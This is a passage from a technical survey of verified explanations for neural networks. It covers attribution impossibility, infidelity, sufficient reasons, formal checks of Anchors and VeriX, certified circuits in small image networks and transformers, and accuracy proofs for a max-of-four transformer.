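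This is a worst case over models, and training might avoid the bad ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten networks on each of eight datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. These results suggest that the theorem is not limited to contrived functions, though the experiments do not cover every use of an attribution.

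Feature rankings have a separate problem when two features carry nearly the same information. Retraining can produce equally accurate models, some of which rely more on the first feature and others on the second. A ranking that stays the same across these models and doesn't tie the two features must be wrong about some of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a four-line proof of this, checked with the program Lean.

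Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to some questions. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover it correctly. The gradient at $x$ is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can query the model directly if its Lipschitz constant is known. Suppose the constant is 1, and somewhere within a range of 0.05 the feature changes the output by at least 0.01. The output must then differ from its starting value on at least a fifth of the range, so 11 random queries will detect a difference with about 91% probability. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, with the same figures, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%.

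### Infidelity, an average over changes

Direct queries can also measure how good an attribution is. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), Yeh and colleagues treat the scores as a prediction. If someone subtracts $I$ from the input, the scores predict a drop of $\phi^{\top}I$ in the output. Infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction over a chosen distribution of changes:

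$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks infidelity down into the distribution of changes to the input, the squared error on each change and the mean that combines these errors. The mean makes infidelity an average-case measure. By Markov's inequality, an infidelity of $\varepsilon$ limits the share of changes with an error of $t$ or more to at most $\varepsilon/t^2$, but it doesn't limit the largest error.

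The choice of distribution can reverse a comparison between two methods. For $f=x_1x_2-x_1x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the gradient is $(0,1,-1)$, and its infidelity compares with that of integrated gradients as follows:

| Scores | One random feature set to zero | Two random features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, (0, 1/2, −1/2) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Gradient, (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 2/3 |

The gradient is perfect for single changes but the worse of the two for pairs. In the example with four features, the all-zero scores also have an infidelity of 0 for single changes and 2/3 for pairs. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing attribution methods minimise infidelity for some distribution of changes, so these methods disagree partly because they use different distributions. They also find that the right amount of smoothing can reduce both infidelity and the explanation's sensitivity to small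 changes in the input.

### Sufficient reasons

The worst-case counterpart drops the scores and sorts the features into two groups. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set $S$ of features that preserves the prediction when they keep their actual values, whatever values the other features take. With $\tilde x$ for the changed input and $X$ for the set of permitted inputs,

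$$\arg\max_c f_c(x_S;\tilde x_{\bar S})=\arg\max_c f_c(x)\quad\text{for every }\tilde x\in X,$$

where $f_c$ is the network's output for class $c$, and the features in $S$ come from $x$ while the rest come from $\tilde x$. For networks that output a number, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, require the output to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ instead.

The whole input is always a sufficient reason, but a useless one. The usual aim is a minimal set, from which no feature can be released without breaking the guarantee. A deletion algorithm finds one the way Hadad and colleagues prune circuits, but with input features instead of components. It starts by holding every feature at its actual value, then considers the features one at a time. It releases a feature if the verifier proves that the prediction stays the same when that feature and all those already released are free to vary.

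In the earlier example of $(x_1-x_4)(x_2-x_3)$ at $(1,1,1,1)$, with features between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.5, the algorithm can free $x_1$ because the output stays at 0. Freeing $x_2$ as well could raise the output to 1, and freeing $x_3$ instead could lower it to −1, so the algorithm keeps both fixed. It can then free $x_4$, because $x_2-x_3$ stays at 0. This leaves $\{x_2,x_3\}$, two features that had scores of zero. If the algorithm starts with $x_2$, it ends with $\{x_1,x_4\}$. Both sets are minimal, and they have no feature in common.

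The explanation is minimal because freeing more features only gives an adversary more options, so a feature that was unsafe to free partway through is still unsafe to free at the end. It need not be the smallest possible explanation, which is usually much harder to find. As with circuits, a query that times out can only make the explanation larger. When a query fails, the verifier supplies an altered input with a different prediction. Wu and colleagues show users these inputs as examples of what would change the decision.

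A probabilistic version requires only that the prediction survive with probability at least $\tau$ when the free features come from some distribution:

$$P_{z}\big(f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\big)\ge\tau .$$

This usually permits smaller sets, but the argument for minimality no longer works, because holding an extra feature can lower the probability. Suppose $f$ outputs 1 if at least one of two fair coins shows heads, and we want to explain the case where the first shows heads and the second tails. With neither coin held, the output is 1 with probability 75%. Holding the second coin at tails lowers that to 50%. With $\tau=0.7$, one pass of the deletion algorithm that starts by trying to free the first coin would keep it held, even though the empty set meets the requirement.

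### Formal checks of Anchors

Anchors, a popular method from 2018, uses sampling to search for probabilistic explanations of this kind. *MAnchors* (2025) describes its output as a rule that covers the input and reaches a precision threshold with a stated confidence, while applying to as many other inputs as possible. A rule's precision is the share of the inputs it covers that receive the same prediction as the original input.

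*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) checks whether such rules hold for every possible input. It uses boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees and are easier to translate into logic than neural networks. One of the models classifies animals using a single yes-or-no question for each of seven classes. To explain why a pit viper is classified as a reptile, Anchors produced the rule that the animal has no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, although the model never uses hair or teeth. A toad in the same dataset also fits this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

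The deletion algorithm gave a longer explanation for the viper: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. These facts fix the scores of the six other classes, and the highest of those scores is −0.0537. The reptile score then depends only on whether the animal is venomous and never falls below −0.0445, so the prediction can't change.

On five larger datasets, Ignatiev and colleagues checked the explanation of every distinct record:

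| Dataset | Features | Anchors rules refuted | Mean size, Anchors | Mean size, minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS, reoffending scores | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

LIME's explanations did no better overall, with 24% to 94% refuted. Checking a rule took 0.05 to 1.33 seconds on average, so runtime is not an obstacle for models of this kind.

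A refuted rule may still meet Anchors' precision target, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it, and that counterexample may be a combination of features that no real person has. The argument for the stricter test is that an anchor was originally described as a rule under which changes to the other features don't matter. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that a rule for which this is literally true would pass the formal check.

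### Verified explanations of image classifiers

VeriX, a system by Wu and colleagues, applies the deletion algorithm to neural networks and limits how much each free pixel's value may change. It measures how much the network's confidence responds to each pixel, then tries to free the least influential pixels first. On handwritten digits, this order left 181 pixels fixed on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

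VeriX's explanations include pixels that a person might ignore. For a handwritten 2, the explanation includes the stroke and part of the black background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) reduces the computation needed by merging neurons with similar behaviour, as abstraction methods for verification do, so a set of pixels that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails only because of the merging, the algorithm splits some merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time. On a traffic-sign network, the average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%.

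| Work and data | Network | Permitted change per pixel | Mean pixels held | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, digits | two hidden layers of 10 units | 5% | 181 of 784 | 175 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues, traffic signs | small convolutional | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 | 14 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues, digits | seven hidden layers of 200 units | 1% | 204 of 784 | 2 minutes |
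| Bassan and colleagues, small photographs | convolutional, 4.2 million weights | 0.1% | 308 of 1,024 | 20 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues, traffic signs | convolutional, 600,000 weights | 1% | 231 of 1,024 | 2.8 hours |

For Bassan and colleagues, the table gives explanation sizes at cutoffs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, but times for complete runs. Without merging, the times were 3.5 minutes, 31 minutes and 6.5 hours, and the explanations at the same cutoffs were about one and a half to two times as large. Wu and colleagues also tested their method on a larger traffic-sign network, with 106,416 ReLUs, using a fast verifier that doesn't split cases. Each image took 2.4 hours, and the explanations are valid but not necessarily minimal. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, and reports that it produces smaller explanations faster.

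Sampling is much faster but rarely produces a sufficient set. In Bassan and colleagues' comparison, Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient on digits, 3% on photographs and 17% on traffic signs. For SIS, another sampling method, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%.

Wu and colleagues tested Anchors differently, by pasting its explanations for digits onto other images. When they pasted each explanation onto 10 images, the prediction stayed the same every time for 85% of the explanations. With 1,000 images, that fell to 37%, so a small test can miss many failures. VeriX might not have done better on this test, because its guarantee only covers pixel changes of up to 5%, and pasting in another image can change a pixel by far more.

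### How far the free features may move

The earliest formal explanations allowed the free features to take any value. A common objection is that such explanations grow too large to be informative. In the German credit results, they fix nine features on average, compared with about two for Anchors. The problem is worse for images, because someone who can repaint a large part of a picture can usually draw a different object there, so the explanation may have to fix most of the picture to prevent this. Wu and colleagues also object that such a guarantee covers many unrealistic inputs.

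They respond by restricting the domain to small changes around the input. The size of the explanation depends heavily on the radius. In Bassan and colleagues' digit experiments, the average explanation had 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 and 219 at a radius of 0.012. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that changing every pixel by 1% at once did not change the prediction, so the explanation at that radius contains no pixels.

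Restricting the domain solves the problem of size but changes what the explanation means. If a quarter of the pixels are highlighted, the guarantee covers only small shifts in the brightness of the others, too slight to erase or add a stroke. It does not imply that the network would recognise the digit from the highlighted pixels alone, as a reader might assume. An empty explanation likewise means that the prediction is robust at that radius, not that the network ignores the image. Explanation sizes are therefore comparable only at the same radius, and a small radius suits questions about noise better than questions about what the network recognises. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the explanation at several radii in one picture, which at least makes this dependence visible.

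### Stability when features return

Another way to restrict the domain is to allow each free feature only two states, present with its actual value or masked. An explanation is then stable if the prediction from the highlighted features alone stays the same when any of the others are unmasked. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, prove relaxed versions of this property for models that are sufficiently Lipschitz with respect to masking. A model can meet this condition by taking a vote among its predictions on many randomly masked copies of the input.

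Suppose each copy keeps any given feature with probability $\lambda$, and that $r$ masked features return. By the same argument as for edited datasets, each class's vote share can move by at most the chance that a copy keeps at least one of these features, which is no more than $r\lambda$. If the leading class has share $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$, the prediction is safe as long as

$$r<\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}.$$

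The method works with any classifier and any attribution method, and Xue and colleagues obtain non-trivial guarantees on image and language models. But the lead can never exceed 1, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the guarantee covers adding back at most four features, even though the classifier sees only about a tenth of the available features at a time. An explanation that highlights a quarter of an image leaves out far more than four features, so the certificate alone doesn't show that the explanation and the full image get the same prediction. The certificate also applies only to the voting classifier, not to the original network, whose predictions may differ.

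Jin and colleagues proposed a probabilistic version in 2025, which measures how often the prediction stays the same when a random selection of features is restored. Sampling can estimate this rate for the original network. If $n$ random selections all leave the prediction unchanged, the failure rate is again at most about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A rare combination of features could still change the prediction.

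Before their work on circuits, Anani and colleagues used smoothing to certify attribution maps. A vote over noisy copies of the image decides whether each pixel ranks among the most important. This protects users from small alterations to an image that are meant to produce a misleading map. As with certified circuits, however, it doesn't limit the influence of whatever the explanation leaves out.

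## Circuits verified over whole regions of inputs

In a sufficient reason, some input features stay at their actual values while a verifier varies the rest. Hadad and colleagues apply the same idea to a network's components. They keep a circuit, replace the output of every other component, and use a verifier to prove that the resulting output stays close to the original network's throughout a region of inputs. This directly bounds the effect of the components left out of the circuit, though so far only in small image networks.

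### Input robustness and patching robustness

Write $f_C(z\mid\alpha)$ for the output of circuit $C$ on input $z$ when the removed components have the values $\alpha$, and $f_G(z)$ for the output of the full network. The region $Z$ consists of small boxes around a few reference inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$. It contains every input that differs from some $x_j$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each coordinate. The circuit is input-robust if

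$$\|f_C(z\mid\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }z\in Z,$$

with $\alpha$ fixed in advance, usually at zero. It is patching-robust if

$$\|f_C(x_j\mid\alpha)-f_G(x_j)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x_j\text{ and every }\alpha\in H(Z),$$

where $H(Z)$ contains every combination of values that the removed components take together when the full network runs on an input in $Z$. An adversary can't set each component separately, as the masks in VPD's search allow. The adversary has to choose one input $z'$ and take all the values from it.

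The verifier can check each definition with a single query on two joined copies of the network. Input robustness uses the siamese encoding described earlier, in which both copies receive the same input. For patching robustness, the full network runs on $z'$, which the verifier varies, while the circuit runs on the fixed input $x_j$. Extra connections copy the value of each removed component from the full network into the circuit. One can compute the reference output $f_G(x_j)$ beforehand, so it doesn't need its own copy of the network.

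A query with three copies of the network covers variation in both the input and the replacement values. One full copy runs on $z'$ to supply the replacement values, another runs on $z$ to supply the reference output, and the third, reduced to the circuit, also runs on $z$. The bound then holds for every pairing of an input with a set of replacement values.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The whole network always matches itself, so a certificate is only informative if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues use the greedy procedure described earlier, working from the last layer to the first. They distinguish four senses in which the result could be minimal, and illustrate them with a toy network of six components. Its inputs are two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it combines its components with XOR (written $\oplus$), which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

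$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the network outputs $x_2$. Here a circuit counts as faithful only if it also outputs $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is indispensable | all six components |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks the circuit | $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ |
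| Subset-minimal | no smaller circuit inside it is faithful | $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

In $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$, removing $v_2$ alone leaves a stray $x_1$, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is correct. The circuit $\{v_2,v_4\}$ outputs $x_1\oplus x_1\oplus x_2=x_2$, and neither component works alone, yet it is twice the size of $\{v_1\}$. (For the weakest kind, the paper's example is $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$. That circuit is in fact locally minimal too, because removing any one of the five changes the output.)

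On this network the greedy procedure removes $v_6$ and then stops at five components, whatever order it tries them in. Repeating the pass until no component can be removed guarantees local minimality, but it takes up to about $n^2$ queries for $n$ components and would still leave five here. A binary search takes only about $\log_2 n$ queries. It removes the first half of the list, then moves the cutoff back or forward until it finds a faithful circuit that stops being faithful when the next component is removed. This guarantees only quasi-minimality.

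### When enlarging a circuit is safe

The greedy procedure gets stuck because $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but the larger circuit $\{v_1,v_2\}$ is not. Faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. When it is monotonic, one greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit, since a component that cannot be removed from a larger circuit cannot be removed from a smaller one either.

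Unlike sufficient reasons, circuits under zero ablation do not automatically have this property, because restoring a component changes its value from zero, which can undo a cancellation.

Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity by requiring both kinds of robustness at once, with replacement values drawn from a region $Z'$ that contains $Z$. Suppose $C$ is faithful in this sense and we add a component $c$. In the enlarged circuit, $c$ takes the value it has on the current input $z$. Since $z$ also lies in $Z'$, the adversary could already have given $c$ that value when it was outside the circuit, so the enlarged circuit can produce only outputs that the verifier has already checked.

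All replacement values have to come from one input, but to reproduce the enlarged circuit, the adversary must give $c$ its value on $z$ and the other removed components their values on a different input $z'$. The theorem therefore assumes that the reachable values are closed under concatenation, meaning that if one group of components can take certain values on one input and another group can take certain values on another, then some input in $Z'$ produces both sets of values.

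That assumption is very hard to satisfy in a network with several layers, because the first layer's values determine the second layer's. If a second-layer neuron is 1 on input A and 2 on input B, no input can produce A's first-layer values and a 2 at that neuron. Taken literally, the assumption can hold only if every component after the first layer is constant across the region. All four networks in the experiments have at least two layers of removable components, and the paper reports no check of the assumption for them. The theorem doesn't establish that faithfulness is monotonic in these networks, though it may be, since the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

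### Blocking sets and a lower bound on size

Monotonicity would also make it possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. A blocking set is a group of components such that every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. Under monotonicity, a single query can confirm that a group is a blocking set, because if removing the group makes the whole network unfaithful, every smaller circuit without the group is also unfaithful.

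Suppose the verifier finds that a network fails without $a$, fails without the pair $b$ and $c$, and fails without the pair $c$ and $d$. A faithful circuit must then contain $a$, at least one of $b$ and $c$, and at least one of $c$ and $d$. The smallest set that meets all three requirements, called a minimum hitting set, is $\{a,c\}$, so every faithful circuit has at least two components. If $\{a,c\}$ passes verification, it is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often find one quickly.

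Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with a network of 34 neurons. They tested groups of up to three neurons, of which there are 6,579, allowing 30 seconds per query and running 14 queries in parallel. No greedy circuit was smaller than the bound, and some matched it exactly. For some digits, the hitting set passed verification.

This agreement would be strong evidence of minimality if monotonicity were certain, but it can mislead when monotonicity fails, as in the XOR network. Removing any one of $v_1,\dots,v_5$ from the whole network changes the output, so the calculation would give a lower bound of five. The greedy circuit also has five components, and the hitting set is faithful, so both results point to a minimum size of five. However, $\{v_1\}$ is also faithful, so the true minimum is at most one.

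### Four image networks

The main experiments used the verifier α,β-CROWN on four networks. One is the digit network, with hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons. The other three are convolutional networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). The TaxiNet network predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft. In the convolutional networks, the removable components are filters, each of which scans the image for one pattern.

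For each dataset, Hadad and colleagues took at least 100 batches of three test images that the network handled well, and derived a circuit for each batch. For the classifiers, the tolerance applies to the logit (raw score) of the correct class. For TaxiNet, it applies to the predicted value, and $\delta=0.92$ is the network's typical error. The comparison procedure, called sampling, uses the same greedy removal but checks the tolerance only on the three images themselves. All removed components output zero.

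| Data | Removable components | Radius $\epsilon$ | Tolerance $\delta$ | Sampled circuits: mean size | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Certified circuits: mean size | Certified circuits: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
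| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a third of a second on average. All the certified circuits hold over their regions by construction, and the experiment shows that certification adds few components. On digits, compared with the sampled circuit, a certified circuit had about four additional neurons and was missing about one.

The failure rates probably overstate how badly sampling performs. Greedy removal continues until the error is close to the tolerance, so a sampled circuit may be off by 4.99 on one image and by 5.01 on a nearly identical one. That would explain why most of the traffic-sign circuits fail within a radius of 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this radius is about a quarter of one brightness step in a standard digital image, so the region contains no other ordinary image. The percentages also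 don't show how far the circuits exceed the tolerance. A fairer comparison would test altered images during removal, or sample with a stricter tolerance than the circuit has to meet, but the experiments include neither.

### Larger regions and stricter tolerances

Certified circuits grow quickly as the region widens. When the radius increases from 0.005 to 0.01, the average TaxiNet circuit grows to 7.9 of the 8 filters, so it rules out almost none of them. On digits, increasing the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the average circuit size from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, and none of the sampled circuits still hold.

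Some of those 28.8 neurons remain only because the verifier failed to prove that they could be removed. Ten of the 34 neurons are outputs, one per digit, and nine of them cannot affect the logit under test. At most 25 neurons can matter, so the average circuit keeps nearly four too many. Removing an irrelevant output neuron leaves two copies of the network that compute the same logit, but at this radius α,β-CROWN evidently could not always prove them equal within its 45-second limit per query. The ReluDiff paper reports the same weakness in older verifiers.

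The tolerance itself permits a good deal. Lowering the correct digit's logit by 2 divides its odds against any other digit by about 7.4, if the other logits stay the same. The certificate doesn't cover the other logits, so it doesn't guarantee that the circuit makes the same prediction as the network. Hadad and colleagues tried two alternatives on the digit network:

| What must hold over the region | Sampled: mean size | Sampled: holds | Certified: mean size |
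|---|---|---|---|
| Correct logit within 2 of the network's | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Correct class keeps at least half its lead over the runner-up | 5.2 | 73.0% | 12.0 |
| All ten logits within 4 of the network's | 25.6 | 6.0% | 28.1 |

Matching the top output's lead over the runner-up is closer to what most people mean by preserving a decision, and it allows a smaller circuit. Matching all the outputs takes more than four fifths of the network, even with twice the tolerance.

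Each certificate is also local. It covers three boxes in the space of images, and another photograph of the same kind of object will almost certainly lie outside all three. In the convolutional networks, a circuit can drop filters but not the dense layers that follow them, so the certified explanation takes those layers as given. Judging by the layer sizes, they hold about 96% of the weights in the CIFAR-10 network and over 99% in the TaxiNet one.

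### Replacing the removed part with reachable values

For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues built the comparison circuits by greedily removing components and replacing their values with fixed ones, either zero (zero patching) or each component's average over 100 random training images (mean patching). They then checked whether these circuits stay within the tolerance when the removed components take any combination of values reachable from a box around the image.

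| Data | Radius, tolerance | Zero patching: size, holds | Mean patching: size, holds | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03, 0.1 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 0.01, 0.5 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005, 2.0 | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01, 0.92 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

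The percentages leave out batches for which the check timed out. This hardly matters for TaxiNet, where 2% of checks timed out, but for CIFAR-10 31% did. The 46.4% for zero patching on CIFAR-10 comes from 32 proofs in the 69 batches that finished, so the true rate over all 100 batches could be anywhere from 32% to 63%.

On digits, the certified circuits are smaller than the ones they outperform, even though the test is stricter overall. This is probably because the test is milder in one respect. The replacement values come from a small box around the same image, so the removed neurons keep almost the same values. A neuron that adds about 7 to the logit everywhere in the box is essential under zero patching, but it can be removed here because its replacement also adds about 7. As the radius shrinks to zero, even an empty circuit passes. The average certified digit circuit has 11.3 neurons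 at a radius of 0.005 and 23.2 at 0.05. In one run of the blocking-set experiment, which also used small boxes, the procedure returned an empty circuit, and Hadad and colleagues excluded it from the results.

At these radii, patching robustness shows that small variations in the removed part do little harm. It doesn't show that the removed part contributes little, which is what resample ablation with values from unrelated inputs is meant to test. The definition allows a much larger region for the replacement values. A region that included other digits would make patching robustness more like resample ablation, but it would also be much harder to verify.

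### Circuits in transformers and language models

Nobody has yet extended these region-wide certificates to an ordinary language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) lists both this work and Gross and colleagues' accuracy proofs among methods that still operate on small models, because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers.

The closest attempt is *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), which began with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, each with only 128 possible inputs: choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket. For both circuits, a solver proved that the circuit's choice always matches a short reference program, that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect it, and that every connection is necessary on at least one input. The solver also proved that the choice survives any change of up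 to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final activations, from which the model computes its output.

To make a model at the scale of GPT-2 easier to verify, Somani trained it with simpler attention and activation functions and then removed its normalisation layers. Even in this model, the search for small, exact circuits mostly failed. A circuit for quotation marks with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. The bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only by keeping all 144 attention heads. Somani therefore changed the model further, replacing the attention pattern of each of the two heads in the quotation circuit with a short symbolic program and adjusting only the weights attached to those programs. The resulting circuit has three connections, and the proofs for all 1,280 listed prompts took 67 seconds.

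This is a much narrower result than a certificate over a region of inputs. The prompts form a finite list, and the removed components are always zero. The only continuous variation occurs in the final activations, after the circuit has finished its work. From there the model computes its scores with a linear map, so the solver can read the safe radius off a formula. If $m$ is the lead of the chosen mark over the alternative, and $u$ and $u'$ are the weights that produce their scores, the choice is safe as long as

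$$\epsilon<\frac{m}{\|u-u'\|_1}.$$

The smallest such radius over the 1,280 prompts is 0.015. Somani also found that the model has another route to the answer that bypasses the two original attention heads. With both heads switched off, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the prompts. With the whole original circuit switched off, it was right on only 710, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. A proof about the circuit alone therefore doesn't show how much the full model depends on those heads.

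Unmodified language models allow average-case guarantees instead. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tests circuits for the gift-giving task in GPT-2 small. Each test runs the model on a corrupted prompt, restores some components to their values on the clean prompt, and measures what share of the preference for the correct name returns. This score lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of its sample mean. About 740 independent runs are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model.

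That calculation requires choosing the number of runs in advance. Asiaee also gives wider intervals that remain valid if the experimenter checks the results after every run and stops when they look convincing. The experimenter can also concentrate on the interventions that seem most likely to fail, provided they reweight each result to match the original distribution. None of this limits the worst case, since a circuit with a mean score of 0.95 could recover nothing on one prompt in twenty.

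## Proofs of model accuracy built from mechanistic explanations

An explanation of a network can shorten a proof about it by showing which inputs the network handles in the same way, so that the proof can cover them together. Gross and colleagues use this to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers over all possible inputs.

### A transformer that outputs the largest of four numbers

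Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy is 0.9992. The $64^4$ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run them all and compare each bound with the true accuracy.

The networks have one attention head and no MLP layers. Each outputs a score for each of the 64 possible answers at the last position in the sequence. Three parts of the network contribute to these scores. The QK circuit determines how much the last position attends to each number in the sequence. The OV circuit converts each attended number into changes in the 64 scores. The direct path bypasses attention and adds a contribution that depends only on the last number.

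Gross and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices together to get tables of these effects, and found a simple algorithm. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, almost regardless of the final number in the sequence. The network exponentiates these scores to get attention weights, so 50 receives about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. The OV circuit then copies the number attended to, so attention to 50 raises the score for output 50 more than any other score. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

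This explanation leaves out the direct path, the effects of a number's position, and many small irregularities in the tables. These seem to matter little. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. But this is only an ablation result, and a proof requires a bound on the effect of everything left out.

### A program that returns a valid bound

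Each proof uses a program $C$ that computes a number from a network's weights $M$ and satisfies

$$C(M)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(x)=\max(x)\}\big]\quad\text{for all weights }M.$$

The right-hand side of the inequality is the network's accuracy when all sequences are equally likely. The proof consists of the written argument for this inequality and a record of running $C$ on the network. The written argument is short and never changes, so the proof's length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

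A program that always returns 0 satisfies the inequality trivially, but its bound is vacuous. Running the network on every sequence gives the exact accuracy, but the resulting proof is extremely long. Useful programs give a tighter bound than the first method and a shorter proof than the second. Because the inequality holds for any weights, Gross and colleagues could develop their programs by studying one network and then apply them unchanged to the other 150.

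The accuracy bound is also a faithfulness claim. According to the explanation, the output is always the largest number, so accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network and the explanation agree. If accuracy is at least 0.9531, the average-case claim holds with $\varepsilon=0.0469$, where the distance is 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ.

To avoid running every sequence, the program performs a pessimal ablation, which gives the unexplained part whichever allowed value hurts performance most. If the network's answer is right even then, it is also right with the real value, because the real value is one of those allowed. With $r$ for the residual's value and $R(x)$ for the values allowed on input $x$,

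$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{r\in R(x)}\mathbf{1}\{\text{the answer on }x\text{ is right when the residual is }r\}\Big].$$

The minimum is inside the average, so the adversary can choose a new residual value for each input but cannot choose the inputs. An adversary who could also choose the inputs would pick a sequence that the network gets wrong, and the accuracy would be zero. But the program also identifies which sequences pass the test, and the network answers all of those correctly. A bound of 0.9531 therefore comes with a worst-case guarantee over an identifiable 95% of the sequences.

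Like most verifiers, the published proofs ignore rounding errors. Gross and colleagues describe how to bound their effect but leave that to future work.

### Reducing 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

The network's attention output is a weighted average, which is never worse than its worst item. This suggests an easy relaxation that lets an adversary distribute attention in any way. The resulting accuracy bound is 0%, because the adversary can make the answer wrong by directing all the attention away from the largest number. A useful proof has to account for how much attention each number gets.

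The cubic proof does this with what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the final one and one other. They prove that the worst case is always a pure sequence. As an example, take a wrong answer and measure its lead over the right one, so that a negative lead means the network is correct. Suppose the largest number has an attention weight of 6 (before the weights are scaled to add up to 1) and contributes −10 to the lead. A smaller number $x$ has weight 2 and contributes 5, and another, $y$, has weight 1 and contributes 20. Ignoring the final number, the leads are:

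| Sequence | Lead of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| largest, $x$, $x$ | (−60 + 10 + 10) / 10 = −4.0 |
| largest, $x$, $y$ | (−60 + 10 + 20) / 9 = −3.3 |
| largest, $y$, $y$ | (−60 + 20 + 20) / 8 = −2.5 |

The theorem guarantees that the mixed sequence falls between the two pure ones. If the network is right on both pure sequences, it is also right on the mixed one, so the program never has to run the mixed sequence.

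The program goes through every combination of the largest number, the final number, the third number and how many times the third number appears, which makes about 179,000 cases for sequences of four. Suppose the largest and final numbers are fixed and different, two positions remain for smaller numbers, and 40 candidates for the third number pass the test. Each of the two positions can hold any of those 40, and the largest number can be in any of the first three positions, so $3\times40^2=4{,}800$ sequences count as correct. Any sequence containing a number that failed counts as wrong.

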